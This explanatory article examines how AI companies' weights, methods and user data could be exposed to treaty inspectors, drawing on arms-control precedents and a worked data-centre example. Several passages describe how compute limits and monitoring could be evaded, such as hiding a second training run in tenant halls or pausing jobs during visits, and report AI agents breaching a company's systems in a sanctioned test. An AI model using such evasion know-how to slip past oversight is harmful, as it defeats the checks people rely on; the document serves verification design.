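# Protecting private AI developers' trade secrets from treaty inspectors

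## What treaty inspection would mean for an AI company

Under proposals for treaty inspection of AI, states that have agreed to limit or monitor advanced AI would send inspectors into the laboratories and data centres where companies build and run it. As of December 2026, no treaty provides for such visits, and no international body employs AI inspectors. The proposals borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical arms control. But most of what the inspectors would examine belongs to private firms, and much of its value depends on competitors not having it.

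Verification means checking that a party to an agreement is keeping its rules. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that a state which restrains its own AI development while a rival continues may put itself at a strategic disadvantage, so governments may refuse any limit they cannot check. One of their example rules would require developers to test whether a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. Another kind of rule would cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Whatever the rule, checking it mostly means finding out which models, data and code a developer used so that inspectors can run tests on them, and these are largely the same things an AI company's security staff guard.

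Inspectors would check that a company's declared activity is what the company says it is, and look for undeclared activity in both known and hidden data centres. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. This would require installing narrow-purpose monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides trust to run computations without revealing the inputs. Baker and colleagues are more guarded about hardware, which they expect determined cheats to get round until engineers have solved a long list of problems. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, by contrast, need little preparation. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend more on people than on devices, and people cannot unlearn a trade secret once they have understood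 it.

Inspection would extend to private companies because they hold the evidence. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Neither government could do this from its own files, so national law would have to require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat would request managed access, in which inspectors can test compliance but must accept agreed limits, such as covered equipment or visits to only a sample of rooms.

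Daley worries that the access that reassures one side also exposes the other. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were useful because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The two sides disagreed about more than the number of inspections, but the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive inspection. An AI agreement could likewise end up covering only what states can check from a distance.

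### The prover, the verifier and the company in between

In a treaty between two states, each government is both a prover, which has to demonstrate its own compliance, and a verifier, which checks the other's. The company did not sign the treaty and is formally neither, but it owns the evidence. Its government may be willing to expose some of that evidence in exchange for access to a rival's laboratories.

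How exposed the company is depends partly on whose inspectors come. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties, dated 1959 to 2015, to distinguish three kinds of inspector:

- **States inspecting each other**, the most common case. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.
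- **A new body that the treaty creates.** The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention and has its own rules on business secrets, fields about 100 inspectors.
- **A borrowed body.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is older than the treaty and carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

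In bilateral treaties, states inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as strong precedent for a purpose-built AI inspectorate, the international body that would employ the inspectors. The percentage alone is weaker support than they suggest, because slightly more than half of the multilateral cases had no institutional inspectors. They argue more convincingly on practical grounds that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

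Under a bilateral deal, the inspectors may work for the government of the country where a company's strongest competitors are based. International civil servants don't work for a rival government, but they could later take jobs in the AI industry, which would like to hire anyone able to understand what a laboratory shows them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the two existing agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for a senior engineer working on frontier AI.

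An AI company would probably face more remote monitoring than site visits. Institutional inspectors in the Uppsala data used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of power-grid data, chip exports and cloud use. Inspectors would visit a site after an anomaly or at a state's request, and only the largest facilities would get routine visits.

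### What the law protects, and when protection ends

The international standard for trade secrets is Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which Taiwan's intellectual property office (TIPO) reproduces in *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*. It protects information that meets three conditions: people who normally handle that kind of information do not generally know it or have ready access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can then act against people who obtain, disclose or use it through dishonest commercial practices, such as breach of contract or breach of confidence. These practices also include acquisition by a third party who knew of such a breach or was grossly negligent in not knowing.

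Article 39 separately requires governments to protect test data that companies must submit, but only data for the approval of new pharmaceutical or agricultural chemicals. That clause doesn't cover files that an AI developer gives to an inspector, so an AI treaty would need its own clause to protect them.

The US Code (2021) contains the American definition of a trade secret, on which civil claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 depend. The definition covers all kinds of financial, scientific, technical and engineering information, including processes and code, however the owner stores it. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because other people don't know it. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, adds that facts an employee has memorised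 can qualify, and contrasts them with the employee's personal skills. By analogy, an inspector who copied nothing could still leave with a memorised trade secret, though the company would struggle to prove it.

Under both definitions, information is a trade secret only while it is kept secret. Once competitors generally know a training technique, it loses that status, no matter who was to blame. A court can make the person who leaked it pay damages but cannot make it secret again. The owner also has no patent to fall back on, because getting one would have meant publishing the technique. Telling a few people who have promised confidentiality does not normally end trade secret protection, so the written terms on which inspectors enter matter. A company that admitted inspectors without such terms would give a later opponent grounds to argue that it had not taken reasonable measures to protect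 its secrets.

### Three kinds of loss

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it once can run the model. A company can physically protect the file by controlling which machines hold it and what leaves the room.

Methods are the know-how behind a model: its architecture, training settings, data recipes and code. Apart from the code, they can be passed on without copying a file. A few sentences about what worked, or about an expensive experiment that failed, might save a competitor months of work. An inspector could learn this from a log, a whiteboard or a staff interview, and searching bags at the exit would not stop them from sharing it.

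Exposing other people's data is a different sort of harm because it falls on third parties with no say in the treaty. A data centre holds the files of customers that rent computing capacity there, and a developer's own servers hold what its users have typed. A hospital or bank that rents a few chips may never learn that an inspection took place. Exposure also hurts the provider, which promised to keep those files private.

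### How secrets already get out

Inspectors would be entering companies whose internal systems are already vulnerable to intrusion. On 26 October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the agents went in through ordinary third-party software for sales, personnel and IT, under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. Cathedral says they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they never reached source code, weights or customers' conversations. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral had spent days attacking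 Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. The systems contained some business contacts and basic account records of customers and partners, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting. The two companies still dispute how serious the intrusion was. For trade secrets, the transcripts and messages are the most worrying, because staff discuss methods in them.

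An insider can obtain secrets without exploiting a software flaw. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the complaint against an OpenAI engineer arrested on 9 October. OpenAI staff had found a recorder, hidden in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Meetings there often covered proprietary research, product plans and technical progress. OpenAI said that month that it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty in early November to a single charge of intercepting oral communications (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). Prosecutors have since alleged that the engineer also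 uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a firm acquire some of the stronger model's abilities without entering the developer's facilities or holding the model's weights. American developers, including OpenAI, have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models. Developers also routinely use the technique to make smaller versions of their own models.

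Inspectors would add more risk for some secrets than for others. Know-how already leaks through suppliers, staff and the models' own answers, and a carefully run inspection might add only modestly to that. Anthropic and OpenAI both said that, as far as they knew, weights, source code and customers' content had stayed out of reach, but an inspection might deliberately bring outsiders close to them. This comparison relies on the companies' own statements and leaves out any undetected theft.

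### A hypothetical site

The site and figures in this example are invented. A cloud provider owns a data centre, and an AI developer rents half the chips in it to train one model.

| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips on the site | 100,000, in 20 halls | Processors built for the arithmetic of AI; 5,000 to a hall if the provider spreads them evenly |
| Developer's chips | 50,000 | The chips that train the model |
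| Other tenants | 2,000 | They share the remaining 50,000 chips, 25 each on average |
| Model size | 1 trillion parameters (10^12) | Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights; the model is "dense", so it uses all of them on every token |
| Training data | 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13) | A token is a word or a piece of one |
| Peak speed of a chip | 10^15 operations a second | An operation is one addition or multiplication |
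| Utilisation | 40% | The share of peak speed that the training run achieves, which leaves 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip |

By a common rule of thumb, training a dense model takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. The run therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The developer's 50,000 chips supply 50,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run lasts 6 million seconds, or about 69 days. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the finished weights fill 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

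If a treaty required states to declare any training run above 10^26 operations, this run would exceed the threshold by a fifth. Inspectors would also be interested in the tenants' half of the building, because a developer secretly using those 50,000 chips could train a second model of the same size in the same ten weeks, and nothing unusual would appear in the records for its own half.

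## Deciding which secrets inspectors must see

What inspectors need to see at the hypothetical site depends on the rule they are checking. They might only have to walk through the halls and count chips, or they might have to read the developer's code and question its researchers. Negotiators can work this out in three steps. They write the rule down exactly, look for the least information that could test it, and then sort the firm's secrets into those that inspectors never need, those that only a machine needs to read, and those that a person has to see or hear. The machine would be an audit machine, a secured computer at the inspected site that runs both sides' approved checks on secret files.

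### Finding the smallest test

Small changes in a treaty's wording can bring many more files into an inspection. Suppose a treaty requires a company to run certain safety tests on its newest model. To confirm that it did, inspectors need to look only at that model and those tests. If the treaty instead forbids the company to release any untested model, inspectors have to account for every model it offers to the public.

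Inspectors can check compliance with some rules while knowing hardly anything about what the chips do. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cap on the computing power a company may own. The company declares its clusters, inspectors look for undeclared ones, and neither side has to discuss what the chips compute. A declaration of ownership is also less sensitive than a declaration of use, which would contain weights and algorithms. If a rule covers only model development, inspectors can mostly ignore the work of serving users once they know how much computing went to each activity.

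Negotiators can also limit what leaves the audit machine. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and the site's 2 terabytes of weights come to 16 trillion bits, so nobody could extract the weights through a list of answers. Algorithms are much smaller, and Baker and colleagues warn that kilobytes of output could leak them. Even ten yes-or-no questions can place a model's parameter count in one of 1,024 brackets if each question halves the range, so the two sides need to cap the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

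The table below sorts secrets for five rules adapted from the types of rule that Baker and colleagues list. This sorting goes further than theirs. The table shows the deepest access that inspectors are likely to need in a routine check, when they don't suspect cheating.

| Rule | Weights | Architecture | Training data | Code | User prompts | Staff knowledge | Business plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
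| Chip count | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never | Person: where chips went | Person: chip orders and deliveries |
| Training-size limit | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Never | Person: who used which chips | Never |
| Required safety test | Machine | Machine | Never | Machine | Never | Person: how the test was run | Person: release date |
| Banned training method | Machine | Person | Machine | Person | Machine | Person: what researchers tried | Person: research plans |
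| Halt on deployment | Machine | Machine | Never | Machine | Machine | Person: what is still running | Never |

None of these rules requires a person to read the weights or take them away. A person can't make sense of a trillion numbers, but software can run the model or compare a digital fingerprint of the file. Staff knowledge is harder to protect, because inspectors have to ask employees how the company ran a test or allocated its chips, and it is hard to stop those conversations from straying into methods.

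A chip count is the least intrusive check and the easiest to start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could begin immediately, given access, by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to confirm that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The secret most at risk is the company's expansion plan. A competitor who saw an up-to-date register of chips and deliveries could work out how fast the company was growing and perhaps when it could start its next large model.

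Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check compliance with a training-size limit without access to code. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group. Links between groups would be fast enough to carry text to and from users but too slow for the data that chips exchange during training. At the site's speeds, one group working alone would need about 74 years to perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations. This could work for the half of the building that other tenants rent, if they only run finished models. But it would also stop a tenant from training a small, legal model across several groups, and better methods of training over slow links would weaken it. The developer's own half needs a different check because the company is openly training a large model there.

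The entries for a required safety test assume a narrow rule about one model. A treaty might instead require inspectors to judge whether the company's safety practices as a whole are sound, and they would then need to see much more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors doing this kind of work have access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. How much they see would depend on the scope of the audit and how confident they need to be. To limit the exposure, Brundage and colleagues suggest that only some members of the audit team read certain material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. For material too sensitive even for that, an AI system could write a summary.

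During a halt on deployment, a company can protect its secrets by switching off its chips, though it gives up business by doing so. Inspectors can see that the chips are off and have no reason to look at prompts or weights. If the company withdraws one model but keeps serving others, a machine has to sample prompts and answers to check that the answers come from a permitted model, and those prompts belong to the company's users.

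An ambiguous result would change which secrets inspectors must see. Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses in which inspectors would first ask for clarification, could then demand longer outputs from the compliance tests, and might eventually read the code themselves. Baker and colleagues accept that reading the code would break confidentiality. A company that has negotiated only the list for routine inspections therefore doesn't know what it will have to show when it is under suspicion.

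### What outsiders can work out from harmless facts

Facts that give little away separately can disclose a secret when someone combines them. Training computation is a good example because there are two ways to estimate it, and both should give the same answer. The European Commission (2025) includes both in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models. The hardware-based method starts from the chips, and the architecture-based method starts from the model, like the rule of thumb used for the hypothetical site. For a dense model:

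chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation = 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose an outsider knows that the developer used 50,000 chips for 69 days (6 million seconds), and that the model has a trillion parameters. The chips' peak speed is in the manufacturer's specifications. Rearranging the equation gives:

tokens = (50,000 × 6 × 10^6 × 10^15 × utilisation) ÷ (6 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^13 × utilisation

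At 40% utilisation, the estimate is 20 trillion tokens, which is exactly what the developer used. If the outsider knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the estimate is between 15 trillion and 25 trillion. A competitor would learn roughly how much data the developer thought a model of this size needed, without seeing any code or training documents.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the guess about utilisation. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 8% for one stage of training, on 64 chips. *Thomson* (2026) reports 85% for a stage that used long sequences, and 35%, with a wide spread, for a reinforcement learning stage. Over a range of 8% to 85%, the site's run could have used anywhere from 4 trillion to 42.5 trillion tokens. Both projects were far smaller than the hypothetical run, and these figures are for single stages, so 30% to 50% may still be a fair guess for the main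 part of a large run. The outsider also needs to know how many parameters the model uses on each token, because the formula counts only those. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so using the total would make the token estimate too low.

An inspectorate could remove this uncertainty by accident. If it published the run's total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, anyone who knew the chips used and the number of days could calculate that utilisation was 40%. Utilisation is itself a secret because it shows how efficiently the company's engineers use expensive hardware. Even if the inspectorate said only that the run exceeded 10^26 operations, the outsider could work out that utilisation was above 33% and that the developer used at least 16.7 trillion tokens.

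The parameter count is probably the best fact to withhold. Big data centres are hard to hide, and their power use may show when a long training run begins and ends. An outsider could use this to estimate the product of parameters and tokens, but without the parameter count could not tell a large model trained on little data from a small one trained on a lot. Inspectors don't need the parameter count if they use the hardware-based method.

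Sometimes inspectors can do without the utilisation figure. *Thomson* compared its larger model with the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations by assuming that the chips had run at full speed throughout. The result, 7.1 × 10^23, was still far below the threshold, so the true utilisation made no difference. At the hypothetical site, 50,000 chips at full speed would take 23 days to reach 10^26 operations. Inspectors could therefore clear a two-week run from the number of chips and days alone, as long as they used the peak speed for the fastest number format the chips support. For the 69-day run, the same method gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^26, which is too high to show whether the run stayed below 10^26.

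Companies close to a limit would therefore have to reveal the most. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the European guidelines accept estimates within a 30% margin of error. For the site's run, that margin extends from 0.84 × 10^26 to 1.56 × 10^26, which includes values on both sides of the treaty threshold. To determine whether the run crossed the threshold, an audit machine would have to read training records or repeat part of the run. If the only consequence of crossing were having to declare the run, the company could avoid that check by declaring it anyway.

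Total computation is already less of a secret from governments than from competitors. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations and keep records of how it made the estimate. A developer that has filed this notice loses little by giving an inspectorate the same number in confidence. But it should check each proposed disclosure against everything it has already filed or published, because a clerk who clears facts one at a time would approve the number of chips, the number of days and the parameter count without noticing what they reveal together.

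### Why a ban on research exposes more than a limit on computing

Inspectors can observe large-scale computing without seeing a company's files, because it needs buildings, electricity and thousands of chips. A new training method may need only a few people and a small experiment, which are harder to observe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley that combines limits on computing with restrictions on research. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop work towards AI that is smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

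The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, so the hypothetical site's run would be 120 times the limit. Developers could get permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but they would have to give inspectors supervised access to all the training code and data, and copies of the partly trained model on request. Inspectors representing the United States and China would be at the facility and have to approve the run in writing. A thousand of the site's chips would reach 10^22 operations in seven hours, so these terms would cover many ordinary experiments as well as finished products.

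Inspectors wouldn't need most of this to measure the size of a run. They would need the code because the draft limits medium-sized runs to techniques on an approved list. A developer with an unpublished technique would have to stop using it or disclose it to the body that keeps the list. If other developers could read the list, getting the technique approved would reveal it to them.

The draft also restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Other restricted subjects include training spread across many sites, AI that does not rely on machine learning, and better AI chips. Some of this research would be illegal, and the rest would be monitored. To check compliance, the two governments could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. In another version, on the website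 If Anyone Builds It, a new international agency supplies the interviewers and auditors. An American laboratory would probably accept an auditor from that agency more readily than one from the Chinese government, though both would see the same things.

Counting chips would do little to enforce such a ban. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, of how much computing went into the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. By his estimate, developers had worked out about half of them with fewer than eight high-end chips, or roughly 10^21 operations. The hypothetical developer's 50,000 chips could do that much computing in 50 seconds, and eight of them could do it in less than four days. Even a very good meter would not detect so small an amount. The benefits of some important methods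 appear only at large scale, and Scher notes that testing those methods would be easier to detect.

Inspectors would therefore have to look at people and documents. Scher lists 28 possible measures, several of which would apply directly to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Software overseen by inspectors could monitor employees' work devices. Companies might have to register research plans before starting and submit results before publishing them. Other software could scan experiment logs and training data. Because AI systems now do research themselves, it would also have to scan users' prompts and the models' answers for forbidden work. This is why the banned-method row is the only one in the table without a "never".

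Scher proposes limiting the loss of confidentiality by automating most of the code review. An AI system would review a company's code and report only what bears on compliance, and people would look only when it flagged something. If this worked, human inspectors would never see most of the code. But they would need proof that the system had reviewed all the relevant code, and the company's engineers might find ways to fool it. The flags would also reveal information, since anyone who received a report that a company had a new training algorithm would learn that it had something worth finding.

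The MIRI draft is unusually explicit about who would receive the information inspectors collect. Its technical body must take precautions to protect commercial secrets, and inspectors may not carry data out of a training facility. But the body must also pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, because neither would trust a neutral body to decide what to share. A company would have to assume that anything in an inspector's report could reach the government of its main competitors. Scher and colleagues allow lighter physical access at some sites, but on grounds of national security rather than commercial value.

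A research ban would make trade secrets somewhat less valuable, since competitors in member states couldn't lawfully apply a stolen new technique. But older unpublished methods might still be useful in permitted training, and all secret methods would regain their value if the treaty collapsed. A secret project could use stolen methods immediately. Scher lists keeping algorithms from spreading among the aims of a halt, and warns that they are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. An inspector who leaked a method could therefore damage the treaty as well as the company.

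A research ban may be worth having even if it exposes many trade secrets. Scher and colleagues argue that a limit on computing would fail without one, because better algorithms would let developers build more dangerous systems within the limit. If they are right, governments can't avoid the exposure by limiting only computing, but they could still narrow the ban. If a treaty named a few forbidden techniques, a machine could search for them, whereas a ban on anything that significantly improves AI would require somebody to understand each new idea well enough to judge it.

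### How quickly secrets lose their value

An inspection does less damage if the secrets it exposes will soon be worthless. For weights, one rough guide is how soon anyone can download a model that performs as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of the best open-weight model, meaning the best model whose weights are public. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

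The gap between open-weight models and leading models depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task the models can complete. A reasonable working estimate is that a leading model's abilities stay out of general reach for three to four months after release.

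However, inspectors might see the weights well before release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and he measures the lag only from a proprietary model's public release. If the hypothetical developer tested its model for two months after training, weights copied on the last day of training would be about five months ahead of the best open-weight model. They could stay valuable for longer to someone who wanted to remove the model's safeguards or study it for weaknesses.

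Raschka's estimate provides very little information about methods. Two developers can reach the same score with different data, different architectures or very different amounts of computing, and one might have distilled the other's model. Publishing the weights doesn't reveal a developer's methods either. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A competitor that had matched the hypothetical model's score might still pay well to learn how the developer filtered its 20 trillion tokens, and the same know-how could improve later models. The 93 days are therefore not a good reason to let an inspector's duty of confidentiality over methods expire after three months.

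Other secrets stay sensitive for different lengths of time. A release date is worthless to competitors once the product is out, and the details of a chip order lose most of their value when the data center opens. Medical or financial details in a user's prompt may stay sensitive for the rest of that person's life, whatever happens to the model. Training data can contain both kinds of secret, since a clever selection of public documents may go out of date while private records in the same dataset stay sensitive.

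Some checks could therefore wait. A company could seal its training records at the time of the run and open them to an audit machine six months later, and the records would still show whether it had respected a training-size limit. By then the weights would probably have lost much of their commercial value, though the methods might not have. Safety tests required before release cannot be delayed, and neither can the MIRI draft's advance approval of training runs. Delay would also disadvantage the other side, because a company that had broken the limit could use the forbidden model for six months before anyone found out.

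## Agreeing before the visit what inspectors may enter, read and copy

Once negotiators know which secrets inspectors must see, they have to write down where inspectors may go and what they may read or take away. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best working model because it sends international inspectors into ordinary private factories. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms expecting a visit, reports about ten inspections a year in the United Kingdom. The inspectors check that companies are not diverting chemicals with lawful uses into weapons, much as inspectors of AI developers would look for a forbidden training run among lawful ones.

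### General rules on information

The Convention's secrecy rules are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, or Confidentiality Annex. The OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs to do its work on time and efficiently. Inspectors may request only what their mandate requires, and as little confidential material as possible may leave the site. Similar rules in an AI treaty would bar inspectors from requesting training code if the treaty capped chips, but perhaps not if it banned research.

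Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the OPCW's Director-General judges that disclosure could harm that state or the working of the Convention. A company cannot classify information and has to go through its government. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, noticed this while states were still negotiating, and suggested requiring governments to consider companies' proposals where necessary. The draft that Greco studied had four levels of information: for the public, for member states, for OPCW staff only, and never to leave the inspected site. The final Annex called for a classification system but left member states to approve it later. Negotiators of an AI treaty would do better to put a site-only level in the treaty itself, since nearly all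 weights, code and training data would belong at that level.

OPCW staff see confidential information only if they need it for their work, and the written description of each post sets out how much its holder may see. Where possible, they store files in a form that does not directly identify the plant. This would do little for an AI developer, because an anonymous file about a 50,000-chip training run could describe very few companies. A more useful rule would be the one that lets photographs, plans and other papers that inspectors need only for one site stay there under lock and key. At the hypothetical site, a locked room could hold floor plans, network diagrams and sealed training-run records that inspectors will not open for six months.

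OPCW inspectors may not record information they come across by chance if it has no bearing on compliance, such as experimental results on a whiteboard. Cameras and software can copy material that inspectors didn't ask for, such as extra lines of a log, so an AI agreement would also have to limit what inspectors' devices store. Inspectors must keep secrets after they leave the OPCW, and their individual secrecy agreements run for five years after their employment ends.

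Inspection reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. According to the UK government, a company inspected in Britain sees a draft, can point out errors and sensitive business information, and must agree to the report's classification. Before the inspectors leave, British officials check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking any documents without the company's full consent.

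A company could still lose secrets through paperwork it filed before any inspector arrived. Under the Confidentiality Annex, every member state routinely receives the others' initial and annual declarations. If an AI treaty copied this rule and required developers to declare their chip counts, training days and parameter counts, every member government could estimate how much data each developer had used. Companies therefore have as much reason to negotiate what they must declare as what inspectors may see.

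### An agreement for each site

A facility agreement settles in advance what inspectors may do at one site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex, it must cover which areas they may enter, how much they may inspect there, which records they may see, how they take and analyse samples, what instruments they use and where confidential papers stay. The US *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, also requires a list of the areas, equipment, computers, records, data and samples that inspectors may not examine. The parties still need a rule for anything on neither list, such as a cluster the company installs after signing.

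The company's government negotiates this agreement with the OPCW, and the company is not a party to it. Under the US Act, the company must be told beforehand, may help prepare for the negotiations if it asks, and may watch them as far as practicable. The Act requires agreements for sites that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, which have limited commercial uses and could serve as weapons, unless the company and the OPCW both think one unnecessary. For sites that handle Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, the company can ask for an agreement.

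Facility agreements also restrict the company. If another state suspects a breach and requests a challenge inspection, inspectors have unimpeded access within the limits the agreement sets, and the two sides negotiate only over access beyond those limits. A developer that had agreed to open a hall could not start covering racks there when inspectors arrived.

According to Greco, the chemical industry strongly supported facility agreements, but critics thought them too expensive, and Sweden proposed abandoning them. Sweden also pointed out that without them the inspectorate would not have to store detailed information about each plant. Cost should matter less for AI if a treaty covers only the largest data centres. The storage problem is more serious, because an intruder who obtained the agreements would learn how every major AI site is laid out. Keeping the technical parts of each agreement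 at the site could reduce this risk.

The US Act also puts several kinds of business data outside chemical inspections unless the Convention requires them:

- financial data
- sales and marketing data, other than shipment data
- pricing data
- personnel data
- research data
- patent data
- data that a company keeps to comply with environmental or workplace health and safety rules

The same exemption covers people and vehicles entering the site, and people and their private cars leaving it.

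The words "unless required by the Convention" weaken the list considerably. Inspectors check that no chemical has gone missing by comparing what a plant made, bought, used, sold and lost, and under the British guide, firms should have sales invoices ready. Inspectors tracing 100,000 AI chips would likewise need purchase and delivery records, though the company could black out the prices. They might need the names of staff who worked on a training run, but not their salaries. An exemption for research data would work if inspectors were only counting chips, but it would defeat a ban on research. It might be worth giving inspectors access to environmental records, because a data centre's filings on electricity or cooling could reveal a long training run that is missing from its job records.

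### Testing managed access on a data centre

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) gives seven examples of how a host can manage access during a challenge inspection to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

| Measure | How it would work in a data centre |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers from offices | Protects release plans and notes on methods, but under a research ban those notes could be the evidence |
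| Cover sensitive displays, stores and equipment | Can hide a cooling system or unusual cabling; inspectors counting chips still need to see labels and serial numbers |
| Cover computers and electronic systems | Suits payroll servers and other machines outside the inspection, but not the AI chips |
| Log off computers and turn off data displays | Hides training results, but also the jobs that inspectors came to check |
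| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Works well: the audit machine can report whether a run crossed a limit and nothing else |
| Let inspectors choose a sample of buildings, rooms or contents | Works well for counting chips; less well for jobs, which can move between halls |
| In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors | Fewer people learn a secret, but colleagues cannot check what the one inspector saw |

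Logging off computers is reasonable at a chemical plant because inspectors can still sample the chemicals in the tanks. In a data centre, inspectors need to examine the computation itself, and logging an operator out normally leaves a training job running but prevents them from seeing what it is. Switching the machines off would also wipe their working memory, including any weights the company had not saved. The UK government describes this measure as logging off *unrelated* computer systems, but few systems at an AI site would be unrelated.

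It would be better to preserve the evidence before hiding it. When notice arrived, the company would save the list of running jobs and a digital fingerprint of its logs, and both sides would seal the copy. Staff could then lock their screens while inspectors queried the sealed copy through the audit machine. Graphs of training results could stay hidden throughout, because inspectors don't need them to measure a run.

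The hypothetical site shows how far random selection could go. Suppose someone is hiding a second run in the ten halls that other tenants rent, and wants to pass 10^26 operations within a year. That takes about 7,900 chips, so one hall of 5,000 is too few. Two full halls would take 289 days. If inspectors picked three of the ten halls at random, the chance of missing both would be:

(8/10) × (7/9) × (6/8) = 0.47

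They would therefore enter at least one of the two halls 53% of the time. With two such visits during the run, each with a fresh selection of halls, the figure rises to 78%. But entering the right hall is not enough, because racks training a forbidden model look like racks answering customers' questions, and an operator can pause a job while inspectors are checking in. Inspectors would need to seal the job records before choosing the halls.

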